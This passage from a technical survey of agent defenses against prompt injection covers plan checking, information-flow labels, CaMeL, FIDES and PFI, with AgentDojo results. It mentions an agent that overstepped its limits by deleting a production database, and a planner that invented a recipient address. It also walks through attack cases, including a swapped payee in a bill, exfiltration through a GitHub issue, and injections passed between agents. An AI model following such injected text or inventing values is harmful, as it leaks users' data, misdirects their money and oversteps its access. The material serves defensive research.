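| DRIFT | The tool results that the isolator reads, and the calls that the validator reviews | Comparing calls with the sequence and checklist | What plan to expect, how to classify tools, which unplanned calls to allow and what text to remove |

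The published prompt for DRIFT's validator contains the request, the original sequence and the current sequence, but no tool results. But the agent chose the current sequence after reading tool results, so an attacker may still affect the validator indirectly. According to the slides, the validator also uses updated tool messages, which would give the attacker a more direct route.

### Fixed plans and updated plans

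A fixed rule can enforce a plan even when the plan is wrong. *ROPE* (Ma et al.) gives an example in which a user said that Lily had emailed a link to a shared document, and asked the agent to download the document, summarize it and email her the summary. The request did not include Lily's address, so DRIFT's planning model made up lily@domain.com and put it in the checklist. The agent later found her real address, lily.white@gmail.com, in her email. DRIFT refused to send the summary there because the address did not match the checklist, so the agent sent it to the invented address. Nobody had attacked the agent, but in real use a stranger might have received a summary of a private document.

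The checklist could have said that the address should come from Lily's email, much as the plan in the Slack example takes the colleague's address from the inbox. This would have fixed the immediate error, but a check that accepts any address in the inbox would also accept one that an attacker had put there. To tell the addresses apart, the defense would have to establish which message came from Lily.

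The same paper describes two more refusals. In one, a user asked the agent to email a colleague the SSH keys linked to a GitHub account, and DRIFT refused the call that reads the keys because its arguments did not match the checklist. In the other, the user asked the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a repository. The instructions required copying the repository, but the original plan did not include that step, and DRIFT refused it. No planner could have reliably predicted the step without reading John's email.

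Li and colleagues measured the cost of a fixed plan by adding DRIFT's parts one at a time to a GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDojo.

| Configuration | Clean utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.55% | 30.67% |
| Fixed sequence and checklist | 43.22% | 2.14% |
| With the validator added | 58.48% | 5.41% |
| With the isolator also added | 57.29% | 1.35% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but also kept the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise do. Allowing changes to the plan recovered most of that loss but more than doubled the attack success rate, which fell again only when the isolator began removing suspicious text. Fixed and adjustable plans performed similarly on tasks with one or two tool calls, but the fixed plan's task success rate dropped sharply on tasks with three or more.

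Progent's fixed policies did better in a similar test with GPT-4o. The first policy alone reduced the ASR from 39.9% to 2.5% without reducing utility. The ASR fell to 1.0% when every update was approved automatically, and to zero with human review. Progent does not require calls to follow a sequence, and in this test a general rule always allowed non-sensitive read-only tools. That rule probably also helps explain why only 6% of the updates were expansions. Most AgentDojo tasks need no replanning, so an agent doing more open-ended work would likely need approval more often.

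In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose agents often have to revise their plans and policies. An outdated interface or a missing software package can break a plan without any attack. During debugging, nobody can list in advance all the files and logs the agent will need to read or change. Xiang and colleagues therefore criticize defenses that keep the original plan throughout, including CaMeL, which turns the request into a program before the agent reads any data.

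They also recognize that attackers can influence the plan when it is revised. They consider Progent vulnerable because the model that rewrites its policy reads unrestricted tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly warns that malicious tool results may cause Progent to relax its restrictions. The solver addresses this only when someone reviews the policy expansions it finds. Shi and colleagues approved all expansions automatically in most of their experiments, to simulate a careless user. If a deployment does the same, an attacker only has to fool the model.

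Xiang and colleagues suggest limiting what the deciding model can read and decide. For example, it might receive a proposed change to the plan in a structured form, but not the web page that led to the change. This would give an attacker fewer ways to manipulate the decision, and developers could train the model for one narrow task. As with Google's alignment critic for Chrome, the model would have less evidence to work with, so it could not confirm that lily.white@gmail.com was Lily's address.

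Another option is to predict less at a time. In *ActGuard* (2026), the agent predicts at each step which tools it might use next, but not their arguments, which depend heavily on what the current call returns. The defense uses the prediction as a reference when it audits the next call, so it does not automatically refuse an unexpected tool. The agent makes each prediction before it reads the current call's result, so an injection in that result cannot affect the prediction. An injection the agent read earlier still could, because the prediction draws on the whole history.

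### Letting the user state the limits

In May 2026, Wang, Li and Tian argued in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users cannot specify every permission before a task begins, because new subgoals appear along the way and whether an action is safe often depends on its meaning. For example, judging whether it is safe to delete all temporary files in a project requires knowing how the user works. Models cannot fully solve this problem by inferring what the user wants, because some of the information needed is in neither the request nor the data.

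An alternative is to let users express their intentions directly by writing policies, approving particular actions while the agent runs, or setting boundaries such as the folders the agent may open. Code can enforce a rule that limits reading to one project folder. If a model were instead asked whether reading a system password file is relevant to fixing a web application, it would have to guess about the user's setup and tolerance for risk, and an attacker could try to influence the guess.

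A paper covering 21 production agent systems found that 16 let users set boundaries, 15 ask for approval at runtime and 14 support written policies. None used what the paper calls intent anchoring, where a defense automatically checks actions against the user's request. The paper treats this as evidence that human participation is more reliable. But companies may also prefer approval prompts because they are easier to build and explain, and the count relies on public documentation. Finding none in this sample also doesn't mean that nobody has deployed such checks, since Google's alignment critic for Chrome compares actions with the user's goal and Meta has used LlamaFirewall in production.

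Wang and colleagues also criticize existing controls. One request to refactor a login module can produce dozens of approval prompts, and users who tire of them may click through without reading or choose "always allow". The agent's permissions then tend to grow and rarely shrink again. Wang and colleagues link the Replit agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025 to a configuration that gave it too much access. Written policies can also fail, because many coding agents read them as ordinary text and apply them with the same model that an injection may have misled.

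They propose asking for approval only when an action is risky and making it easier to withdraw permissions. Models could also draft policies for users to edit, or ask about ambiguities in a request before the agent starts. They argue that more capable models will still need such measures because they will lack information the user never gave them.

For bill payments, a user might set a standing rule that the agent may send money only to verified contacts, an example Xiang and colleagues also use. Code could enforce this rule without interpreting the bill, and the rule would block a payment to an attacker who is not a verified contact. It would also block the first payment to a new electricity company. The user could approve that payment, but would need to check the account number against a source other than the bill.

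## Labeling data and checking labels before a tool call

Progent checks each call's tool and arguments but, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, does not track where the arguments came from. Information-flow control (IFC) tracks this with software that attaches security labels to data, passes the labels on to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks them before an action. An integrity label marks whether data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label marks who may read it. Ordinary code compares the labels, so an injection that manipulates the model cannot change the result of the check.

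### Origins in Biba's and Denning's models

In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published a model for keeping classified data on government computers from people without the right clearance. Kenneth Biba adapted the approach to protect data integrity. *SPA* (August 2026), an agent defense, draws on both models for its rules that sensitive data should not reach unauthorized destinations and untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs.

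Biba's model has two rules. A program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to that level, and a program may not write to anything above its level. Under the first rule, an agent loses its trusted status when it reads a stranger's email. The second rule then prevents it from making a payment. Narisetty and colleagues note that a defense needs both rules, the first to record the contamination and the second to block the action.

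In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning put such rules into a general mathematical form and derived them from the requirement that they be consistent. If a program may copy a value from a to b and from b to c, it must also be allowed to copy the value from a to c. A result must also be at least as restricted as each of its inputs. Otherwise, a program that may not copy a secret number could add zero to it and copy the sum.

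Security classes that meet these requirements form a lattice. This is a partially ordered set in which any two classes have a least upper bound, the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both. (A lattice has greatest lower bounds too, but agent defenses can do without them.)

### The order on labels and the join

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the lattice to agents in a system called FIDES. In its notation, x ⊑ y means that label y is at least as restrictive as label x. The join, x ⊔ y, is the least upper bound of the two labels, and data derived from several inputs gets the join of their labels.

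The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Their join is

T ⊔ U = U,

so a summary of one trusted document and one untrusted document is untrusted.

A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. A smaller set is more restrictive, so {A, B, C} ⊑ {B, C}, and the join of two sets is their intersection:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Only B and C may read anything derived from both documents, because only they are allowed to read both originals. A full label is a pair such as (U, {B, C}), and the software joins each half separately.

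Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a June 2026 post about prototypes developed with GitHub, illustrates the join with an inbox. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. After the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

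{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent may not send the reply to Marco automatically. If Priya had copied Marco on the email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out. Nobody is attacking the agent in this example. The labels prevent an ordinary mistake.

The reply gets this label even if it doesn't mention sales, because the software cannot reliably determine which parts of a model's input affected its output. The software instead keeps a context label, which combines the labels of everything the planning model has read so far. In the basic agent that Costa and colleagues describe, every tool call and every argument the model writes inherits this label. Denning's survey of earlier systems describes a similar method in a processor designed by Leo Rotenberg, which combined the classes of all the objects a process had read. Using a context label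 is deliberately cautious, and over a long task it can severely restrict the agent, a problem known as label creep.

### The trusted-action and permitted-flow policies

Labels only record where data came from and who may read it. A policy determines what an agent may do with labeled data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give each tool f a maximum label π_f for the context in which the model decides to call it, and a maximum πᵢ for each argument. If ℓ is the context label and ℓᵢ is the label of argument i, the software allows the call only when

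ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument.

Two policies, both taken from Costa and colleagues, cover most practical cases:

- **Trusted action.** The model must have decided to make the call in a trusted context. Formally, π_f = (T, ⊤), where ⊤ is the most restrictive confidentiality label, so the data may be as secret as it likes but the integrity label must be T. The same limit applies to any argument that has to be trusted.
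- **Permitted flow.** If a call sends data d to recipients R, all of them must be entitled to read d. Formally, π_d = (⊤, R), where ⊤ now stands for any integrity label. If d has the reader set S, the condition S ⊑ R means that S contains everyone in R.

Tools that fetch data without sending any out need neither policy. Kolluri and colleagues generally require a trusted action for consequential tools, but they accept either policy for tools that send data out. An agent that has read only trusted data may therefore send a private document to a new reader, on the assumption that the user wanted this. After reading untrusted data, it may send the document only to people who could already read it. An injection could still make the agent send an unwanted message, but could not make it reveal the document to an outsider.

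When a tool call has to satisfy only one of the two policies, the integrity label also affects whether data can leak. In the inbox example, the combined rule stops the reply to Marco only if at least one of the emails is untrusted. If a company labeled all mail from its own employees as trusted, the same reply would count as a trusted action and the software would send it.

### The bill payment under both policies

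At the start of the December bill task, the agent has read only the user's request and the system prompt, so its context is trusted. It then calls read_file, which needs no permission. If the file is untrusted because an outsider may have written part of it, the context label becomes T ⊔ U = U, and the trusted-action policy treats all later payments alike.

| Proposed call | Context label | Result under the trusted-action policy |
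|---|---|---|
| Read the bill | T | Allowed |
| Pay the genuine payee | U | Blocked |
| Pay the attacker's account instead | U | Blocked |
| Make a second payment to the attacker | U | Blocked |

The policy stops both forms of the attack, including the swapped payee that Task Shield and PlanGuard would have trouble detecting. It also blocks the payment the user asked for, because both account numbers come from the same file and carry the same label.

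Checking permitted flow would not distinguish the electricity company from the attacker either. The policy blocks sending the file's contents to both if only the user may read the file, and allows both if the file is public. The software could tell them apart if it knew which account belonged to the company, but then it could check the account number directly.

Costa and colleagues measured how policy checks affect task completion on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. When there was no attack, the checks reduced the basic agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. The rate for travel tasks hardly changed, because many of them use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks. They also found that the checks reduced successful attacks on the basic agent from 152 to zero.

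A system can ask the user to approve a blocked call instead of refusing it. Many agents already ask before every consequential action, and Kolluri and colleagues argue that these agents are the fair baseline for comparison. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that always asked needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels and policies reduced this to 32.4 without lowering the completion rate. The calculation assumes that the user approves legitimate calls and rejects malicious ones.

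### The Microsoft and GitHub prototypes

The June prototypes use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Microsoft puts labels in a metadata field called _meta, in both the agent's tool calls and the results, so that software that doesn't recognize the labels can ignore them. A label can apply to a whole message or to one part of it. In one example, an agent's call to post in a Teams channel is labeled untrusted overall, but the text of the post is labeled trusted and has two permitted readers.

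A tool's server can use the same field to publish its policy. The prototypes write policies in Rego, an existing language for access rules, and a policy can allow a call, deny it or require a person's approval. The sample policy for the Teams channel allows any post the agent decided on in a trusted context. For other posts, it fetches the current list of channel members and compares it with the permitted readers. The post goes out if every member may read the text; otherwise, the user sees a request for approval that identifies the people who would gain access.

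The labels and policies run in several products:

- **GitHub's MCP server** can attach labels to the files and issues it returns.
- **GitHub Copilot CLI**, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting called FIDES_IFC. It updates a context label after each tool result and enforces policies for selected GitHub tools. At the time of the post, it did not cover all tools or support other MCP servers.
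- **Microsoft Agent Framework**, a toolkit for building agents, includes a version for developers. Microsoft's documentation describes it as experimental and available only in Python, with a .NET version to follow.
- **An open-source gateway** adds labels to servers that don't provide them. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its output, write a function that computes its labels, and write or choose a policy.

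Microsoft illustrates the purpose of labels with an attack on coding agents. A stranger opens an issue in a public GitHub repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent with access to both could copy the private data into a public comment. With labels, reading the issue marks the context as untrusted, reading the private repository marks it as private, and the policy forbids public posts from a context with both labels. An agent that works only with public repositories can still post without approval, so a malicious issue could influence what it writes there.

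These formats are not yet part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. A March 2026 post on the MCP blog lists a draft proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, along with four related proposals. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the draft after encountering problems in production. Microsoft planned to seek the MCP community's agreement on its own format. *Flowsh* (November 2026) extends the approach to an agent's command shell, using the same kinds of labels to control it.

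### Assigning the first labels

The rules for combining labels are simple, but someone has to decide what label each piece of data starts with. Narisetty and colleagues call this decision the trusted base of the approach and find it underspecified in every system they surveyed. If an attacker's text is initially labeled as trusted, every later check can work correctly and still allow the attack.

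Costa and colleagues' results on AgentDojo avoid much of this difficulty. The benchmark has no labels, so they marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant the labels covered every place an attack would appear. A company labeling its own data has no list of those places. The results show that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a company's labels would be right.

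Labeling data takes judgment, as GitHub's rules show. *ifc* on pkg.go.dev (2026), the documentation for GitHub's labeling code, treats files in public repositories as untrusted because anyone can propose changes to them, and files in private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can change them. That seems reasonable, but a collaborator could add a document that a stranger wrote. The documentation labels issues in private repositories untrusted, while Microsoft's June post describes them as trusted. The documented version dates from May, and the code is no longer in the same place in the latest release, so the rule may have changed.

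Confidentiality labels require similar guesses. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, and acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. The software will block a call unnecessarily if it misses a reader, and could allow a leak if its list still includes someone who has lost access.

Developers will also forget some labels. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in FIDES a forgotten label defaults to trusted. That is true of unlabeled content in Agent Framework, but Microsoft's documentation says the output of an unlabeled tool defaults to untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, but it does so only for integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads passwords, its output counts as public and passes the confidentiality check on a tool that posts comments. The June post suggests a safer rule of labeling as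 private the results of any tool that requires authentication. *APPA* (2026) instead gives unlabeled results a separate "Unknown" label, rather than assigning them a position in the order that may be wrong.

### Covering every tool and naming the right actions

A label check protects only the tools that go through it. Denning found such a gap in ADEPT-50, a military time-sharing system. ADEPT-50 tracked the classes of all the files a process had opened, but according to its published description, a process with top secret clearance could still write to an existing file of a lower class, and so could copy a top secret file into an unclassified one.

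An agent has many ways to send data out. If the software checks the tool for posting comments but not the command shell, the agent could send the same text with a shell command. Links can also leak data, because a web address can contain private data that reaches the attacker's server when someone opens the link. Costa and colleagues therefore block outgoing messages that contain untrusted links, unless the agent's context was trusted when it decided to send them.

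Saved data needs labels as well. Suppose an agent copies a stranger's email into a notes file and reads the file the next day. If the software treats the user's notes as trusted, the email loses its label. *Kairos* (2026) prevents this by combining the labels of everything the agent has already read and attaching them to any location the agent writes to.

Even with full coverage, the policy has to identify which actions are consequential. One AgentDojo attack adds an event with no participants to the user's calendar. Costa and colleagues' policy allows this because the event reveals nothing to anyone else. They do not count it as a successful injection, although AgentDojo does, and they note that a stricter policy could block it. A user who relies on the calendar might disagree that the attack failed.

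The policy must also cover the right arguments. For send_money, Costa and colleagues check the label of the decision to pay but ignore the labels of the arguments. This makes no difference for the basic agent, whose arguments all inherit the context label. But if an agent can pass on an account number without reading it, the decision could be labeled trusted even when the number is not.

### Pasted text and results with several authors

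Costa and colleagues assume by default that everything the user types is trusted and public. If the user pastes in a stranger's email, the context label stays at T (trusted), and the trusted-action policy allows whatever the agent decides to do. If a tool call only has to satisfy one of the two policies, the agent may also send private data to anyone. Because the user's request is assumed to be public, a password typed into it would have no protection.

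A system could label the pasted text separately from the rest of the message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes deciding which parts of the context to label separately as an open challenge, and suggests using existing boundaries such as those between system, user and tool messages. Those boundaries do not help here, because the pasted email and the request are in the same user message. An interface could record which text the user pasted, but pasted text is not always untrusted, since people also paste their own notes and account numbers. Labeling the whole message as untrusted would block every consequential action from the start.

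A tool result can also contain text from several authors. A list of emails may include messages from the user's manager and from strangers, so if the whole list gets one label, that label has to be "untrusted". GitHub similarly labels the whole result of a search across several repositories private if any matching repository is private.

Finer labels are possible when the data has a clear structure. FIDES can label each field of a result separately, so a sender address authenticated by the mail server could be trusted while the body of the email is not. Agent Framework can label each item in a list. Ma and colleagues use the divisions a platform already provides, such as separate messages, each with an identified sender, but treat a result without such divisions as a single entry. The December bill would be a single entry, so any line an attacker added would share its label.

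Labeling each field separately also does little if the agent reads the whole result, because the context label combines the field labels again. The planning model can benefit from a trusted sender address only if it can read the address without the message body, so FIDES replaces untrusted fields with variables whose contents the model does not see.

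## Keeping untrusted data out of the planning model

A context label marks everything the planning model writes after reading untrusted data as untrusted. Suppose the user types the recipient's account number for the December bill, and the agent only needs the amount from the file. Once the agent has read the file, the trusted-action policy blocks the payment, even though the user supplied the account number. The model has read both the request and the file, so the software cannot determine which one the number came from.

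This uncertainty would disappear if the planning model never read the file. Software outside the model could hold the file's contents, pass them between tools and label each value separately. Several defenses work this way. They all keep injected text from adding steps to the plan, at least until the planner asks to read that text, but they differ in how they handle a value that an attacker has changed.

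### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an agent into two language models and an ordinary program. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. The program, called the controller, runs the tools, stores their results, and gives the privileged model only names that refer to them.

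If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and then have $VAR1 summarized. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and shows it to the user when the privileged model issues that command. An instruction in the email to delete the inbox might spoil the summary, but the quarantined model cannot delete anything, and the privileged model never receives the instruction.

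The controller has to hide the summary as well as the email from the planning model, because a manipulated summarizing model can repeat an injection in its output. Willison allowed an exception for answers the controller can verify, such as one category from a fixed list.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

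In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind described another weakness. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model can plan every step correctly without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to extract the address from them, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker.

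### CaMeL

The DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, introduced CaMeL to address this weakness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. For the December bill, a simplified program might look like this:

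```
bill = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
payment = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the amount due and the account to pay in [bill]",
    output_schema=Payment
)
send_money(
    recipient=payment.account,
    amount=payment.amount
)
```

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the real AgentDojo file, which lists a car rental and requests a transfer of 98.70 to a particular account. The planner never receives this text. Its only information about the file is that the quarantined model will return an account and an amount, because the program requires them.

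This program fixes the control flow, meaning which tools can run and in what order. It calls send_money once, and an injected request for a second payment cannot change that. But the program does not ensure that the tools receive the right values. An injection can still change payment.account, and the program would then pay the attacker without departing from the plan.

CaMeL therefore attaches metadata, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds, one listing the sources a value came from and the other listing the people who may read it. The interpreter also records which values the program used to compute each new value, so payment.account inherits the bill file as a source. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

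A policy for send_money could allow a payment if the recipient comes from a trusted source or is on the user's list of known payees, and require the user's confirmation for any other account. Like the rule about verified contacts, this would catch the swapped payee but also interrupt the first payment to a new company. In the example with Bob, a policy could check whether the owner of the extracted address is allowed to read the document.

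Separate labels help most when the values in a call have different origins. If the user had typed the account number, the planner could have written it directly into the program. The policy could then treat the recipient as trusted and the amount as untrusted, which a context label cannot do.

The arrangement can also improve privacy. Extracting values is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's device, and the company providing the planner would never receive the tool outputs. The arrangement still requires someone to write and maintain the policies.

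### CaMeL's completion rate and token costs

Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo as 53.6% clean utility, 54.5% utility under attack and no successful attacks. In their own runs, an undefended GPT-4o agent had 83.0% clean utility and a 57.7% attack success rate. The comparison is approximate because they could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a higher completion rate of 67% but do not name the model.

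Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that, on the median task, CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Their table of token counts gives smaller median ratios, about 1.8 for input and 2.2 for output. The mean ratios are about 3.6 and 6.1, so some tasks must have used many more tokens than the typical one.

The cost depends heavily on how many situations the plan must cover. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. The planner has to write long programs that cover many possible screens, and in one evaluation it accounted for $3.90 of the roughly $5.40 spent on tokens.

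*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) reports a version that used only about a fifth as many tokens per successful run as an ordinary computer-use agent. It wrote one plan at the start and left most of the work to the quarantined model. The paper also tests a second agent, whose planner can query data and decide to trust particular values. That planner used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent's single model, before discounts for cached text. These figures cover only successful runs, so they don't measure how often each agent finishes its task.

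### FIDES and variables the planner can open

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planner chooses one tool call at a time and can respond to what it learns. After each call, the software compares the labels on the result with the context label. It hides a piece of data in a variable only if showing it would make the context label more restrictive. The planner can therefore see trusted fields, such as the amounts and dates of bank transactions, but not the untrusted descriptions.

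The planner can complete some tasks without seeing the untrusted data itself. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The channel names are untrusted, so the planner sees only variables, which it passes to the tool that reads messages. The messages are hidden too, but the planner can see how many each channel contains. One channel is empty, so the planner adds Alice to it.

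When the planner needs to know more, it has two options. It can put a question to a quarantined model, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable whose label combines those of the context and all the variables used. Or it can open a variable and read the contents itself. Their label then joins the context label, and the trusted-action policy blocks later consequential actions, as it would for the basic agent. (A policy may make an exception for very limited answers, such as yes or no.)

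For the December bill, FIDES can hide the file in a variable, query the quarantined model separately for the amount and the account, and pass both answers to send_money without showing them to the planning model. The context label stays at T, so the decision to pay counts as trusted.

The account number is still untrusted. Because Costa and colleagues' policy for send_money ignores the labels on arguments, it would now allow a payment to the attacker's account as well as one to the genuine payee. Hiding the file makes the payment possible but provides no evidence that the account is correct. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy that requires a trusted recipient, but this would again block both payments.

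### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Costa and colleagues classify tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the tools return. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, and let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the data are in state d, leaving out queries to the model. The task is **data independent** if

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

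which means that at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data contain. Otherwise the task is **data dependent**. In their examples, a call that passes on a variable counts as the same action regardless of the variable's contents.

The table shows which designs can complete three of their example tasks when every consequential action must come from a trusted context.

| Task | Basic agent | Variables only | Variables and a quarantined model |
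|---|---|---|---|
| Send the top three emails to someone on Slack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarize the top three emails and send the summary on Slack | No | No | Yes |
| Create a calendar event if one of the emails asks for a meeting | No | No | No |

The first two tasks are data independent, although the second needs a model to read the emails. The third is data dependent because the agent should create an event only if it finds a meeting request. FIDES can open a variable to check for a request, but the policy will then block the new event unless it makes an exception for a yes-or-no answer.

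CaMeL can also handle this task by writing the condition into its program in advance, although untrusted data then determines which branch runs. It cannot complete a to-do list whose items call for tools the planner did not anticipate. FIDES can open the list and read the items, but the trusted-action policy will block any consequential actions they require.

Paying the December bill is data independent because the agent follows the same steps whoever the payee is. It reads the file, extracts two values and sends the money. The classification describes these steps, not whether the values are safe, so swapping the payee does not change it.

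Costa and colleagues classify 26 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as ones an agent can complete by passing on variables, and another 51 as ones that also require a quarantined model. They classify the other 20 as data dependent, including 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared the basic agent, an agent that can pass on variables but never read them, and the full FIDES agent. The table shows clean utility with policy checks for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

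| Model | Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | Variables only | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.25% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1 | Basic | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1 | Variables only | 26.0% | 4.0% | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| o1 | FIDES | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four suites, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. It did worse only in the travel suite, where policy checks had only slightly reduced the number of tasks the basic agent completed. Hiding data there helped little and made planning harder. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that changed the context label. In one Slack task, it requested the channel list even though the user had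 named the channel.

Costa and colleagues counted no successful injections against FIDES or the variables-only agent when policy checks were on. Without the checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could open a variable and follow instructions inside it. None succeeded against the variables-only agent, even without the checks.

Some of the completed tasks were lucky guesses. Every travel task requires reading untrusted data, yet the variables-only agent with GPT-4o completed 44% of them. Costa and colleagues found that the planner sometimes recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings. In a banking task, it assumed that the only transaction on January 1 was the New Year's gift the user had asked about. AgentDojo also counts some tasks as complete when the agent correctly does nothing. The variables-only agent with o1 completed only 4% of the travel tasks, which suggests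 that o1 guessed much less often than GPT-4o.

FIDES also takes more turns than the basic agent, because each question to the quarantined model is a separate call. Kolluri and colleagues later built PRUDENTIA, an agent that takes further turns to reason about whether to open a variable. They found that most of the input tokens came from a cache, which lowers the cost of the longer conversations.

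### Prompt Flow Integrity and invented values

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) presents PFI, a system that uses a similar separation but relies more on the user's approval. Before untrusted results reach the trusted agent, PFI replaces them with data IDs such as #DATA0. The trusted agent can pass an ID to a tool or ask an untrusted agent to extract something from the data it stands for. By default, the untrusted agent has no access to tools, and PFI replaces its answers with new IDs.

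PFI asks the user only when the trusted agent passes a data ID to a tool that the untrusted agent may not use, or when the trusted agent needs to follow instructions contained in the data. If the user approves those instructions, PFI treats the text as trusted and adds it to the trusted agent's context. FIDES would let the planner read the text without asking the user, but would then mark the context as untrusted.

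For the December bill, PFI would show the user the account number and its source before making the payment, but the user would again need another source to check the number against.

Kim and colleagues report that PFI raised their combined measure of security and task completion on AgentDojo from 27.84% to 55.67%, with no successful attacks. PFI has more difficulty with tasks that depend more on outside content. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues measured a clean utility of 15.0% for PFI, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent.

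Masking can also lead an agent to make up a value it cannot see. Costa and colleagues saw such guesses in their tests, and they repeatedly instruct the FIDES planner not to invent email addresses, variable names or answers. PFI's trusted agent also works with masked values. If it needs an account number and has only #DATA1, it should pass on that ID, but it might write a plausible number instead.

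PFI's rules would not catch this mistake, because they check for data IDs and an invented number contains none. The number would count as trusted because the trusted agent wrote it. The invented address lily@domain.com in DRIFT's checklist caused a similar problem. In both designs, the model that must supply a value has not read the data that contains it.

### Passing data between agents

In larger systems, one agent often delegates work to others, and each treats the message it receives as its user's request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows that protecting every agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system.

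In their demonstration, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent coordinates the task, a second reads the database, and a third sends messages. The database contains an injected instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents follow their plans correctly, but the coordinating agent's program inserts the retrieved text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treats that request as trusted and writes a program that sends both the Slack message and the email.

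Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any system with at least two such agents and one untrusted tool is vulnerable to it.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message and a set of variables. The interpreter does not allow the message to depend on any tool's output. Retrieved values must be passed as variables, which keep a record of their sources and permitted readers and stay hidden from the receiving planner.

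They tested the extension on a version of AgentDojo that divides each suite's tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without a defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. But the tests used the benchmark's existing attacks, which never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defense. They also ran CaMeL without data-flow policies, so the results show that multi-CaMeL protects the plan but don't show whether it would catch a swapped account number.

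CaMeL itself caused most of the drop in completed tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models.

Most failures occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes one agent asked another for records from particular dates, and the second agent couldn't find them and returned records from nearby dates instead. The first agent then used the wrong data because its planner never read the reply.

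### Checking the program before it runs

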